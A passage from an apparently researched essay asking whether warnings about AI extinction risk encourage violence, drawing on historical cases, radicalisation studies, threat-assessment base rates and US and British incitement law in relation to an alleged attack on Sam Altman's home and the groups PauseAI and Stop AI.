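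The Rwandan militias and the lynch mobs were groups, and much of RTLM's effect came through recruitment, so an attack by one isolated man would need a different explanation. The victims were also much easier to reach, because perpetrators in Rwanda often lived in the same village as the people they killed, while few people live near the chief executive of an AI company.

Research on who responds to mass messages gives critics of doom messaging more support. Danning describes work on Nazi radio which found that antisemitic propaganda increased hostile acts where antisemitism was already strong but backfired where it had been weak. Similarly, the American counties where violence followed the film's arrival had more past lynchings than the other counties that showed it. Both findings fit Weiss-Blatt's argument about the most vulnerable listeners better than the idea that a message gradually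 makes a whole audience violent. But the film helped the Klan grow in all sorts of places, not just the most racist ones, so the audience's existing hatred can't fully explain the film's effects.

### The phone mast fires

In spring 2020, people in Britain and several other countries set fire to mobile phone masts, apparently because they believed that new 5G mobile technology was causing Covid-19. Northumbria University's *Belief in 5G Covid-19 conspiracy theories linked to violence reveals Northumbria study* mentions reports that British telecoms engineers were harassed and threatened with murder.

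The 5G theory is an uncomfortable comparison for people who warn about AI because, like doom messaging, it accused technology companies of deploying something deadly. It had spread widely only a few months before the phone mast fires, and no army or political party organised them. Many believers thought the authorities were hiding the truth, so they didn't expect officials to fix the problem.

Jolley and Paterson (2020), in *Pylons ablaze*, surveyed 601 British people on 10 April, while the attacks were going on. The more strongly people believed the 5G theory, the more they thought the fires were justified, with a correlation of 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Belief also correlated with willingness to do something similar, at 0.31. Willingness was low overall, though, averaging 1.23 on a scale from 1 to 7.

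Jolley and Paterson also tested whether believing the theory made people angry and the anger made them approve of violence. Anger played a tiny role, though a larger one for people with paranoid tendencies, who think others mean them harm. Each extra point of belief went with an extra 0.44 points of approval for the fires, and anger accounted for only 0.01 of that. If the belief leads to support for violence, most of its effect must come about in some other way, perhaps because people think burning a mast would protect others. In that case, delivering a warning calmly might not be enough to make it safe.

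Like the surveys on fear of technology, this one can't show whether the belief came before the approval of violence. Its participants came from a paid online panel, and nearly three-quarters were women, though men commit most arson.

The 5G fires also differ from the AI case in ways that matter. Believers thought 5G was already making people ill, while warnings about superintelligence concern future harm. They could also find an unguarded mast near home and might expect that destroying it would protect their street, whereas burning down one building would not protect a street from a superintelligence. If the 5G fires do have a counterpart in AI, it is more likely to be sabotage of a data centre or a power cable than an attempt to kill an executive.

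### George Tiller and his killer

In May 2009 Scott Roeder shot and killed George Tiller, a doctor who performed late abortions, in the foyer of Tiller's church in Wichita, Kansas. Critics blamed Bill O'Reilly, a Fox News host who had discussed Tiller on nearly thirty episodes since 2005 and repeatedly used the phrase "Tiller the baby killer". O'Reilly replied that what he had said about Tiller was true and that his enemies were exploiting the murder. American courts have ruled on when anti-abortion speech amounts to a threat, which is a separate question from whether the broadcasts contributed to the killing.

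Tiller was in danger years before O'Reilly took up the subject. Someone bombed Tiller's clinic in 1986, and an activist, Shelley Shannon, shot him in both arms in 1993. Roeder traced his opposition to abortion to a religious conversion in the early 1990s. He subscribed to a newsletter that defended killing abortion doctors. Leading speakers on AI refuse to give that kind of explicit permission for violence. O'Reilly's broadcasts may have kept Tiller in Roeder's mind or strengthened his resolve, but nobody can tell whether he would have acted without them.

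Two months before Roeder murdered Tiller, a jury acquitted Tiller of breaking Kansas's abortion law. Roeder testified at his own trial that "the legal process had been exhausted" and that babies were dying every day. His explanation has a closer parallel in the AI debate, where a reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay asked what to do when the law refuses to act. Roeder's testimony is only one killer's defence of himself, but it suggests that speakers should be at least as careful about calling lawful politics hopeless as about describing the harm.

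The murder also achieved part of what Roeder wanted, because Tiller's family closed the clinic. Yudkowsky's argument that violence is futile applies less well to Tiller than to an AI executive, because few doctors were willing to do Tiller's work. Someone who looks at Tiller's case might not notice that difference.

Seven people have killed eleven others in attacks on American abortion clinics and their staff since 1993, or roughly one killer every five years. Only some of the seven had close ties to activists. Over the same period, tens of millions of Americans have believed that abortion kills a child. We can't tell from this rate how many of the killers would have stayed peaceful without the movement's rhetoric. But it is a rough guide to the danger when many people believe that named people are committing mass killing, and it suggests rare attacks by individuals rather than a wave of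 attacks.

### Arsonists who mostly spared people

The Earth Liberation Front is the clearest case of an environmental cause that accepted serious crime but tried to limit it. It began in Britain in 1992 and spread to North America as a loose network of small cells. Under its guidelines, members were to inflict economic damage on those who profit from destroying nature and take every precaution against harming any living thing. In 1998, members burned down buildings at the Vail ski resort in Colorado, causing about $12 million in damage.

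The FBI counted more than 1,200 crimes claimed by environmental and animal rights extremists in the United States between 1990 and mid-2004. Yet the Earth Liberation Front (ELF) does not seem to have killed anyone. Luck must have played a part, since arson is dangerous, but the group's activists also mostly kept to their rule against hurting people. They did so even though they were willing to risk decades in prison for their cause and many of them thought industry was destroying the living world.

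The ELF's record is a problem for both sides of the AI dispute. It gives campaigners some reason to think that rules about violence are more than public relations. But a cause with many lawful supporters still produced a violent fringe that operated for years, and unconnected groups had to keep answering for its crimes. The ELF's rule about violence also gave no protection against someone who had never accepted it.

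### Kaczynski wrote his own doctrine

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who had moved to a cabin in Montana, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995. He built much of his case against technology from books, especially those of the French philosopher Jacques Ellul, and had no movement to radicalise him. In 1995, seventeen years after his first bomb, he got newspapers to print his manifesto by threatening to kill again.

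Ted Kaczynski's private writings suggest that his anger did not simply follow from his theory about technology. In a 1971 journal entry, he called the motive for his planned violence "simply personal revenge". He was writing essays against technology at about the same time, so the anger and the ideas may have developed together. Either way, no campaign group could have prevented the bombings by softening its language.

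A radical environmentalist journal may have influenced Kaczynski's choice of one victim, however. He said he killed Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive, in 1994 because Mosser's firm had helped Exxon repair its image after an oil spill. The firm denied working on the spill, and Kaczynski seems to have got the claim from the journal. If so, the journal's accusation helped direct violence that he had begun long before. Warnings about AI may similarly have given Moreno-Gama a target, even if something else made him violent.

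Kaczynski turned to violence without anyone urging him to, but his own writing has since become a mass message, and the man accused of the Rome plot allegedly took inspiration from him. Unlike most doom messaging, Kaczynski's writing defends killing, and he had killed people himself.

### Warnings of catastrophe without much violence

All of these cases came to mind because somebody committed violence. Choosing cases this way is called selecting on the outcome, and it can make almost any belief look dangerous. To find out how often warnings of catastrophe lead to attacks, a researcher would have to list movements based only on what they said, then count the attacks their followers committed. No such list seems to exist, but it would certainly include the campaigns against nuclear weapons and climate change.

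The campaign against nuclear weapons is probably the best comparison with AI safety. Its supporters warned that a technology could kill nearly everyone, perhaps very soon, and that a few identifiable people controlled it. They also asked for an international agreement to stop an arms race. In June 1982 about a million people demonstrated in New York. In November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear war devastates Kansas.

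The movement against nuclear weapons involved very little violence. Some activists broke into weapons plants and hammered on missile parts, then waited for the police. The closest thing to the attack critics now fear came in December 1982, when a 66-year-old man named Norman Mayer, acting alone, drove a van up to the Washington Monument. He said it was full of explosives and demanded a national debate on nuclear weapons. After a ten-hour siege, the police shot him dead and found no explosives in the van. One such incident among so many frightened people suggests that the risk from the message was tiny.

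Opposition to nuclear power was somewhat more violent. In 1982 a Swiss activist fired rockets at an unfinished French reactor but hit nobody. In Spain the Basque separatist group ETA kidnapped and murdered the chief engineer of the Lemóniz nuclear plant in 1981 and killed one of his successors the following year. The government later abandoned the plant, which counts against the claim that violence never works. But ETA had been killing people for more than a decade before the kidnapping. It adopted a popular environmental cause, as the anarchists who attacked technology sites in Meudon, Pisa and Bourges seem to have adopted opposition to AI.

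The climate movement has warned of mass death for decades, and millions of people joined its school strikes in September 2019. Members of Extinction Rebellion, which is named after the outcome it fears, have blocked roads, and other climate activists have thrown soup at the glass over famous paintings. None of these activists are known to have killed anyone, but a few people have turned to serious sabotage, such as the Vulkangruppe, which attacked power cables in Germany.

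Defenders of doom messaging could make the same mistake in reverse by citing only these campaigns. Nuclear weapons and their makers had armed guards, and blame for climate change is spread across billions of people. Neither movement depended on social media the way 5G rumours did. Neither a few large movements nor Tiller's murder can show how dangerous warnings and accusations are in general.

### What carries over to AI?

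Words can cause violence even though the attacker decides whether to attack. People in Rwanda who joined a massacre made a choice, but some of them would have chosen differently if a hill had blocked radio broadcasts from reaching their village. Similarly, someone who hears that AI will kill everyone could choose violence they would not otherwise have chosen.

The 10% from Rwanda and the fourfold rise in lynchings can't be used to estimate the effect of campaigners who ask people to write to Congress. RTLM's listeners had orders, impunity, loot and militias. Without those, the effect might fall to almost nothing, or some of it might remain because people still believed they were about to die. The anti-nuclear movement gives some reason to expect that very little would remain, though the 5G fires are some reason not to assume the effect would be zero, particularly for unguarded property.

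The cases also suggest that some doom messages are riskier than others. "This could kill everyone, and here is the treaty we need" is much like the nuclear campaign's message, while "These people are murdering your children, and the government will never stop them" is closer to what Roeder believed. This is a judgement from a handful of histories, not a measured difference, but speakers could avoid the second kind of message without hiding how dangerous they think AI is.

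A study like Ang's would be hard to run on AI warnings because there have been too few attacks. Suppose a campaign showed videos to a randomly chosen half of the country and quadrupled the risk of an attack there. The next attacker would come from that half with a probability of 80%, compared with 50% if the videos had no effect, so a single attack would be weak evidence either way. Even if every attacker came from that half, it would take five attacks to make chance an unlikely explanation, since that would happen about 3% of the time if the videos had no effect. So far there has been one attack with a known link to fear of extinction, and the warnings its alleged perpetrator heard were available to anyone online.

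## Who is vulnerable, and can an attacker be identified in advance?

Critics such as Nirit Weiss-Blatt worry mainly about the most vulnerable listeners. Researchers know a fair amount about the traits attackers tend to share, but millions of peaceful people have the same traits, so nobody can use them to pick the next attacker out of a large audience. The chances of identifying an attacker are much better once someone has made a specific threat or started to prepare.

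### Vulnerable to what?

A vulnerable person might believe a warning too readily, conclude too readily that it justifies violence, or be unusually likely to act on that conclusion. Someone who is vulnerable in one of these ways may not be vulnerable in the others, because a trait that makes people approve of violence can have little to do with whether they commit it.

The best evidence for this comes from Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, who combined 127 studies from 20 countries. They looked separately at radical attitudes (thinking that violence for a cause is justified), radical intentions (being willing to use it) and radical acts. These are some of the correlations they found:

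| Trait | Attitudes | Intentions | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being male | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Unemployment | 0.05 | 0.06* | 0.19 |
| Anger | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.20* |
| Thrill-seeking | 0.31 | – | 0.19 |
| Criminal history | 0.29 | – | 0.35 |
| Believing that a powerful rival group threatens one's own group's survival | 0.35 | 0.26 | – |
| Radical attitudes | – | 0.48 | 0.30 |

An asterisk means that the true figure could easily be zero, and a dash that the review gives no estimate.

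Men approve of political violence only slightly more than women do, but they commit far more of it. Judging by the squared correlations, sex accounts for about 1% of the variation in attitudes and 15% of the variation in acts. Unemployment is also more closely linked to committing political violence than to approving of it. A poll that identified people who approve of violence would therefore find a rather different group from the people who commit it.

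The figures for acts are the least certain, because few studies include people who have been violent. The estimate for being male comes from seven samples, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.61. The strongest correlation with acts, 0.63, was with previous imprisonment. That would not have helped identify the accused man in the Altman case, who had no criminal record, according to his lawyer.

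Depression and anxiety were almost unrelated to radical attitudes (0.00 and 0.04). The belief that a powerful rival group threatens the survival of one's own group was much more strongly related to them. This fits the suspicion that fear matters less than having somebody to blame, though the rivals in those studies were people, not machines.

### Lonely, aggrieved or consumed by a cause

Young men who feel lonely are unusually accepting of political violence. *Youth, Loneliness and Political Violence in the U.S.*, by Maese and Ritter, describes a Gallup survey of more than 20,000 American adults in the summer of 2025. Overall, 16% said it was sometimes OK to use violence to achieve a political goal. Among men aged 18 to 29 who often or always felt lonely, 45% said so. Among equally lonely young women, 25% did, and among people over 60 loneliness made very little difference.

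The question is vague, as Maese and Ritter acknowledge, and the group is large. The United States has more than 25 million men aged 18 to 29. Even if only one in ten is often lonely, 45% of those lonely men would be over a million people.

A sense of belonging also seems to protect people elsewhere. Joshi, Hruschka and Sabic-El-Rayess, in *Radicalization in Context*, analysed interviews with 59,758 adults in 53 countries. People who felt that they belonged and had control over their lives were less likely to justify terrorism, and people who had gone without food, medicine or other necessities were more likely to. The associations were modest. A typical difference in hardship (one standard deviation) went with 17% higher odds of justifying terrorism, and a typical difference in how much people valued living in a democracy went with 19% lower odds. (The model's estimates are in logarithms,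 and convert as e^0.16 ≈ 1.17 and e^−0.21 ≈ 0.81.)

General worry about war, crime and terrorism had no reliable link with justifying terrorism after the researchers adjusted for other factors. That is some evidence against the idea that fear of catastrophe makes people violent, though the interviews took place between 2017 and 2021, before most people had given AI much thought. The researchers also set a very low threshold for justifying terrorism, counting anyone who answered 2 or more on a scale from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10.

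In the United States, feeling wronged may matter more than real hardship. Armaly and Enders found that a sense of being a victim predicted support for violence better than income, education or health insurance did. People who felt victimised by the system and also had served in the military and held authoritarian views were in the 99th percentile of support for violence, although most veterans are far below that level.

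In the newest study, *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested the twelve strongest correlates of radical intentions from the Wolfowicz review against each other among 10,407 people in 40 countries. The three that stood out were a readiness to excuse violence in a good cause, "obsessive passion" for the cause, and a feeling that one's group suffers discrimination. The particular group or party people supported added little predictive power.

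The first of these is nearly circular, since saying that a cause excuses violence is close to saying one would use it. Obsessive passion is more informative. It describes people whose cause has taken over their lives and their sense of worth, unlike those who care deeply but can set the cause aside. Both traits also predicted willingness to use violence among 80 jihadists in Spanish prisons, though the feeling of discrimination mattered less there. A message that nothing else matters next to extinction might encourage obsessive passion in some listeners, but nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

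### What attackers have in common

Other researchers start with people who attacked. In *What do closed source data tell us about lone-actor terrorist behaviour?*, Gill, Corner and colleagues used British police files on 49 people who had carried out or planned lone-actor terrorism between 1995 and 2015. About half were religious extremists and nearly a third were on the far right. Few had worked out their ideas alone. Almost 88% had read or watched a wider movement's propaganda, and 59% had been in touch with members of such a movement online.

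But those figures need a base rate. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) compared 125 lone-actor terrorists with 2,108 ordinary adults. The terrorists were more likely to have a criminal record, a diagnosed mental disorder or military experience. They were also more likely to have had a recent crisis, lost a job, dropped out of education or become increasingly angry before the attack.

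Ordinary adults, however, were more likely to report a death in the family, money troubles, difficult relationships or being ignored by somebody important to them. They averaged 5.3 stresses from the less sensitive part of the questionnaire, compared with 3.2 for the terrorists. This doesn't show that terrorists lead easier lives, because the ordinary adults were describing their own past year, while researchers had to reconstruct the terrorists' lives from outside, and few records mention something as minor as a broken promise. But setbacks are so common among ordinary adults that a life story full of them, which a reporter can assemble for almost any attacker, explains very little about the violence.

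Exposure to extreme material is common too. Nearly 20% of the ordinary adults who answered the question about it had engaged with an extremist group's propaganda. The terrorists had done so more often, but they were not clearly more likely than the public to have read manifestos by, or material about, other lone attackers.

A recent crisis in an attacker's life may matter more than the cause the attacker claims to serve. *The role of grievance in fatal family violence* describes research comparing lone-actor terrorists with people who committed mass killings in schools and workplaces. Most of the differences between them were superficial, and crises shortly before the attack were common in every group.

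### How common is mental illness?

Lone attackers have higher recorded rates of mental illness than people who attack as members of a group. Corner and Gill (2015), in *A False Dichotomy*, estimated that a lone actor's odds of having a mental illness were 13.49 times those of a group member. For example, if 3% of group members were mentally ill, about 29% of lone actors would be.

A later study, summarised by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, found mental disorders in 40% of lone actors, about 20% of people who attacked alone on a group's behalf, just over 5% of pairs and under 3% of group members. *An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2024), which covered 143 convicted attackers, found that pairs were more like lone actors, and that both had significantly more mental health problems than group members.

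The contrast with ordinary people is much smaller. *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour* (Sarma, Carthy and Cox, 2022) estimates that 29% of the general population receive a diagnosis of mental disorder at some point in their lives, compared with 17.4% of terrorists of all kinds. In the British police files, 16 of the 49 lone actors (32.7%) had a history of mental illness or personality disorder, barely above the general rate. The main exception is schizophrenia, which had been diagnosed in five of the 49 (about 10%), compared with 1% or less of the public.

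These rates could all be quite inaccurate. Sarma and colleagues judged every study they reviewed to be at high risk of bias, partly because many relied on news and court reports that may not mention an illness. Illness among group members may be especially easy to miss. In Dutch forensic reports, *Psychopathology of Young Terrorist Offenders, and the Interaction With Ideology and Grievances* found a disorder or clinically relevant symptoms in 77% of young offenders who had acted with others and 69% of older ones. But only about two-thirds of the offenders had such a report, and they may have been the ones who seemed unwell.

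Even if mental illness really is more common among lone attackers than among group attackers, that doesn't prove that illness makes people attack. Groups may turn away recruits who seem unstable, so those who do become violent have to act alone.

### Illness and ideology can work together

The evidence suggests that many attackers are both mentally ill and radicalised, though people tend to argue after an attack about which of the two the attacker was, as they have about the man accused of attacking Altman's home. In the British files, 43 of the 49 lone actors had consumed a movement's propaganda and six had not, so at least ten of the 16 with a history of mental illness must have consumed it.

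Corner and Gill found an even closer connection. Lone actors with a mental illness were about 18 times as likely as the others to have a spouse or partner involved in a wider movement. An estimate that large probably rests on few cases and could be far too high, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if the ill attackers acted on private delusions unrelated to politics. Lone actors with a mental illness were also more likely to be under stress, to have recently experienced prejudice and to be facing a change in their lives.

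Illness and ideology could contribute to violence in different ways. Illness may lead a person to lose his job and friends, or make a distant danger feel immediate, but it doesn't give him a particular company to blame. An ideology can do that, and can also make violence seem honourable.

An attacker with a diagnosis may therefore also have been influenced by doom messaging, and a manifesto doesn't rule out mental illness. Silke's *Make out that the fellow is insane* calls mental illness a "usefully simplistic answer" that can hide stronger causes, but blaming rhetoric alone is also simplistic.

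### Extremists who stayed peaceful

Researchers rarely compare attackers with peaceful people who share their beliefs. According to Clemmow and colleagues, a systematic review of research on violent extremism found just six studies with control groups of any kind.

Jamie Bartlett and Carl Miller compared terrorists with nonviolent radicals and found that the two groups were equally religious and alienated, and had experienced similar discrimination. But the terrorists were less likely to have a job and generally had less education.

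Studies of warning signs often lack a comparison group too. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (Amman, Kupper and Meloy, 2026) reviewed the case of Robert Bowers, who murdered 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018. It used the TRAP-18, a checklist of 18 signs that a person may be moving towards an attack, and found 72% of them. We can't tell from this figure whether Bowers could have been identified in advance unless we also know how many of the signs an equally hateful man who never hurt anyone would show.

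*Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* describes a study that made such a comparison. It looked at 58 American "sovereign citizens", who reject the government's authority. All had committed crimes, but only 30 had done anything violent or dangerous. Four of the checklist's signs of an approaching attack were more common among those 30:

- preparing for an attack
- identifying with earlier attackers or seeing oneself as a soldier for the cause
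- telling other people about the intention to do harm, which researchers call leakage
- feeling that violence is the last resort.

The violent ones were also more likely to have a frustrated career and a personal grievance combined with moral outrage. The checklist classified 44 of the 58 cases correctly (75.9%), while calling everyone violent would have been correct for 30. In a second study, half of the 18 signs distinguished 33 attackers from 23 people whom the authorities had considered dangerous but dealt with before any attack.

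These samples are small, and the researchers studied cases whose outcomes were already known. But since all 58 people in the first study came from the same movement, belonging to it can't explain why some turned violent and others didn't. The last of the four signs also gives some support to the worry about telling people that no lawful remedy is left.

### Ten attackers among a million readers

Even a test far more accurate than any that exists would fail if someone used it to look for future attackers in the general public. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people read a warning about AI and ten of them will later attack somebody. A test that catches 90% of future attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would identify nine of the ten, but it would also flag about 10,000 people who would not attack anyone.

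| | Future attackers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged by the test | 9 | About 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | About 990,000 |

Only about one in 1,100 of the people flagged would be a future attacker. The police would have to investigate 10,000 people to find nine of the ten future attackers. For half of those flagged to be future attackers, the test could wrongly flag only about one harmless person in 110,000.

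Real warning signs do far worse. In the British files, 73.5% of lone actors had expressed a desire to hurt others, but 12.8% of the ordinary adults in *The Base Rate Study* admitted to the same. Among the million readers, this sign would pick out about seven of the ten attackers and 128,000 other people.

Adding more traits, such as being young, male, lonely or ill, would narrow the search but still leave a great many harmless people. Wolfowicz and colleagues warn that false alarms can stigmatise whole communities and make efforts against radicalisation seem illegitimate. People who fear AI might well stop reporting worrying friends if they thought the police regarded all of them as suspects.

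### Acting on a specific threat

The same imaginary test would work well on people already reported for specific threats or preparations. Suppose friends, colleagues or companies have reported 100 such people, and ten of them intend an attack. The test would flag nine of those ten and about one of the other 90. It works better here because the reporting has already excluded most people who don't intend an attack.

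Other people often have a chance to identify a lone attacker in advance. Gill (2019), in *Lone Actor Terrorism and the Internet*, reports that in 86.5% of cases other people knew about the attacker's grievances, extreme ideology and desire to hurt somebody. *Scattered Attacks* points out that many lone actors have personal ties to radical networks. The people who notice may therefore include other activists.

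But people who know that a man is angry may not know his plan. In the British files, 63.3% of the lone actors had a bystander who saw some of their planning or preparation. Typically the bystander neither knew what the man intended nor sympathised with his aims, as when someone noticed a colleague looking at bomb-making manuals at work. One person may see the manuals, another may hear a threat, and a third may know that he has just lost his job.

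Amman and colleagues recommend threat assessment teams, which can combine such information to find out whether a person has a target, a weapon and a date, and whether he has recently had a personal crisis. The team can then arrange treatment, warn the target or call the police. A vague remark such as "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs" would justify asking questions but hardly an arrest. Stop AI's warning about Sam Kirchner was specific enough to act on.

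Nobody can say exactly how many attacks this approach prevents, because some of the 23 people whom the authorities dealt with in time might never have attacked anyone. But it involves a much easier question than which of a million frightened readers is dangerous, and nobody has to decide whether the fear is reasonable.

### Harmless to nearly everyone

Bélanger and colleagues found that willingness to use violence was fairly flat among people who seldom excused it, then rose sharply among those who excused it more. If the same pattern holds when an individual changes, a message that led everyone to excuse violence slightly more would hardly change most people's willingness to use it, but would greatly increase the willingness of those already near the point where it rises sharply. The surveys questioned each person only once, so they can't show whether this happens.

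Researchers could use a case-control study to test whether alarmist messages about AI contribute to violence. They would compare people who had attacked a technology company or its staff with similar people who had not, looking at what each group had read and watched beforehand. The two groups should be equally ill, isolated and angry, but they should not be matched on fear of AI, because the messages may lead to violence by creating that fear.

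Suppose that 30% of the peaceful group had followed doom messaging closely, and that following it tripled a person's risk of attacking. The expected share among the attackers would then be

(0.3 × 3) ÷ (0.3 × 3 + 0.7) ≈ 56%.

Researchers would need data on roughly 25 to 30 attackers to have a good chance of telling 56% from 30%, and only one known case is linked to fear of extinction.

Researchers could get an answer sooner by also studying credible threats and foiled plots, which police forces and AI companies already record. But most people who make threats never carry them out, so the results might not apply to attackers. The most useful records would show whether people immersed themselves in warnings about AI before or after they began to talk of violence.

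## Are groups that forbid violence responsible for what individuals do?

Daniel Moreno-Gama had posted on the public forums of both PauseAI and Stop AI before someone firebombed Sam Altman's home, and both groups had rules against violence. After his arrest, they condemned the attack and said he had never been a member, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Critics think a group can forbid violence and still be partly to blame for it. American courts would almost certainly not hold either group responsible for the attack. Moral responsibility is harder to judge, but the case against PauseAI is weaker than the case against Stop AI.

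### The rules and how the groups enforced them

PauseAI has the stricter rules. It prohibits violence and rejects civil disobedience that breaks the law. Joep Meindertsma founded it in the Netherlands in May 2023, and it has grown into a network of local chapters, with a separate American organisation, PauseAI US, under Holly Elmore. Elmore told Goldman that PauseAI vets volunteers and tightly controls its messages so that nobody associates it with extreme views. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who founded Stop AI in 2024, had both been involved in PauseAI, but Elmore said she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law in protest.

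Elmore, who was on her way to lobby Congress when the attack happened, called it a "horrible event" and said that people were smearing PauseAI by linking it to the suspect, who had posted on a global public server and not in the channels where PauseAI US organises. Tan emphasises the six "community roles" that Moreno-Gama held on that server. On Discord, a role is a label attached to a user's account, and many servers let members choose their own, so these roles don't necessarily mean that anyone at PauseAI gave him any responsibility.

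Tan also alleges that PauseAI's moderators once deleted a member's post warning them about violent rhetoric on the server. He doesn't quote the post or say when it appeared. If the moderators removed the warning and ignored the rhetoric, they failed to enforce PauseAI's rule.

Stop AI allows its members to break the law but not to hurt anyone. Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, and in December 2025 he went to jail, accused of defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI. The group says that when Moreno-Gama asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, it answered with a firm "yes", and he then stopped posting.

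Stop AI was slower to act against its own leaders. In September 2024 Reichstadter wrote his remark about putting bullets through AI developers' heads. The group says it removed him in 2025, so he stayed for at least three months. In April 2026 it said that its current leaders were committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements", which sounds like a tacit admission that its former leaders' statements had fallen short of that.

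Valerie Sizemore, one of the group's five co-leaders, said some members were anxious about being associated with the attack. But she thought the attack made nonviolent organising more important, "to give people something other than violence to do". If she is right, critics who drive frightened people out of peaceful groups may make attacks more likely.

### What campaigners actually said

Tan's essay lists many quotations meant to show that the movement's rhetoric "was never subtle". Some of the harshest have no named speaker, and most of those with a clear origin look milder in context.

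Tan writes that Eliezer Yudkowsky called for airstrikes on data centres, but doesn't mention that governments would carry out the strikes to enforce a treaty.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt points to a 2024 documentary, *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, in which Elmore holds a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI" and urges activists to understand how little time may be left. But Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that Elmore is "never advocating violence, but is raising the stakes about doom". She objects to the belief Elmore expresses, since the wording is not inflammatory.

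A statement by Stop AI is harder to defend. In November 2025, after a member of its legal team had served Altman with a subpoena on stage, the group said its nonviolent protests aimed to hinder OpenAI's "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on earth". The statement doesn't call for violence, but "attempted murder" accuses OpenAI's staff of wanting everyone dead. That is false on any reasonable view of their motives, and such an accusation makes an attack look like self-defence. Tan says a 20-year-old read the statement and drew that conclusion, but no public evidence shows that Moreno-Gama read it.

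Reichstadter's remark is the worst of those with a known author. He described what people would do if they took the danger seriously enough, and didn't tell anyone to shoot. But he presented killing AI developers as a proportionate precaution, and he is not known to have withdrawn it.

### What American law punishes

In 1964 Clarence Brandenburg, a leader of the Ku Klux Klan, invited a television crew to a rally in Ohio where armed men burned a cross. He said that if the government kept suppressing white people, "there might have to be some revengeance taken". An Ohio court convicted him of advocating violence as a means of political reform. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) and ruled that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if he intends to cause imminent lawless action and his words are likely to cause it. That test still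 applies.

Ordinary doom messaging meets no part of this test, because the speaker doesn't want a crime, no crime is imminent, and hardly any listener will commit one. Reichstadter's remark would probably be lawful too. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Court protected a protester who had shouted about taking the street "later", reasoning that a call for disorder at some indefinite time does not call for imminent disorder.

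*NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) more closely resembles the dispute about campaign groups. In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began a boycott of white merchants. Some people attacked those who broke it. In a 1969 speech, Charles Evers, an official of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), told listeners that if any of them were caught in the "racist stores", "we're gonna break your damn neck". The merchants sued, and a Mississippi court ordered the NAACP, Evers and many other boycotters to pay about $1.25 million.

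The Supreme Court reversed this. The trial judge had found no violence after the 1969 speech, and most of the violence in 1966 had come weeks or months after an earlier speech by Evers. The Court also ruled that a member is liable for what others in the group do only if the group has unlawful aims and the member personally intends to further them. The NAACP would have been liable only if it had authorised the violence or approved it afterwards.

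Under these rules, PauseAI is unlikely to be held liable. It had forbidden violence before the attack and condemned it afterwards, and the accused man was at most a minor participant in the group. Stop AI is in much the same position over the attack on Altman's home. But the Court added that if violence had followed Evers's strongest language, there would have been a serious question about whether he was liable himself. A campaigner who talks about bullets might therefore be liable if violence follows.

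American courts treat threats separately from incitement, and they can punish a threat even if it leads to no violence. In 1995 the American Coalition of Life Activists, an anti-abortion group, published posters declaring named doctors "guilty" of crimes against humanity, some of them with home addresses. It also gave information on abortion providers to a website called the Nuremberg Files, which crossed out the names of murdered doctors and greyed out the names of wounded ones. The posters contained no explicit threat, but posters in the same style had appeared before the murders of three other doctors. In *Planned Parenthood v. American Coalition of Life Activists* (2002), a federal appeals court ruled six to five that, in this context, the posters were threats.

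Nobody has established such a pattern with AI executives. If someone did, a poster that called an executive guilty of attempted murder and gave his address might become punishable, even if the same words had been lawful before. The document police found on Moreno-Gama allegedly listed names and addresses, so campaigners have good reason to avoid anything similar.

*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) narrowed the law on threats. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, some of them telling her to die. A Colorado court convicted him because a reasonable person would have found the messages threatening. The Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must also show that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that he knew of a substantial risk that people would take his words as a threat of violence and spoke anyway. Saying "I was only joking" may therefore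 be no defence for someone who knew that people might well take him seriously.

Plaintiffs have also tried to hold organisers liable for negligence. At a 2016 protest in Louisiana against police violence, someone threw a heavy object and badly injured an officer, who sued DeRay Mckesson, one of the organisers. A federal appeals court allowed the claim to continue although Mckesson had neither thrown the object nor told anyone to. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2024, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted that *Counterman* had since made clear that the First Amendment doesn't allow liability for incitement based on negligence alone. A trial judge ruled for Mckesson later that year. If such claims succeeded, an opponent could bankrupt a peaceful movement by suing it over a stranger's crime.

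### Britain's broader offence

Campaigners in Britain, such as ControlAI, work under a stricter law. The Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime to publish a statement that a reasonable person would probably understand as encouraging terrorism, directly or indirectly. The publisher must intend the statement to encourage terrorism or be reckless about whether it does. The violence needn't be imminent, and prosecutors don't have to show that the statement encouraged anyone. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

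Under British law, praise for an attack counts as indirect encouragement if readers could reasonably conclude that they should copy it. Some of the comments strangers posted on Instagram after the firebombing would therefore be legally riskier in Britain, provided the attack met the legal definition of terrorism. Reichstadter's remark might be too. Saying that AI will probably kill everyone would still be lawful, because it doesn't encourage an attack. An aggressive prosecutor might argue otherwise if a campaigner who made that prediction also praised people who had used violence to prevent disasters.

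The British offence covers more of the speech that critics worry about, but it also leaves speakers less sure what is lawful. A historian who admires the plot to kill Hitler presumably doesn't want readers to bomb anyone, but a jury would decide whether that admiration counts as encouragement by judging how a reasonable reader would react.

### Whose act was it?

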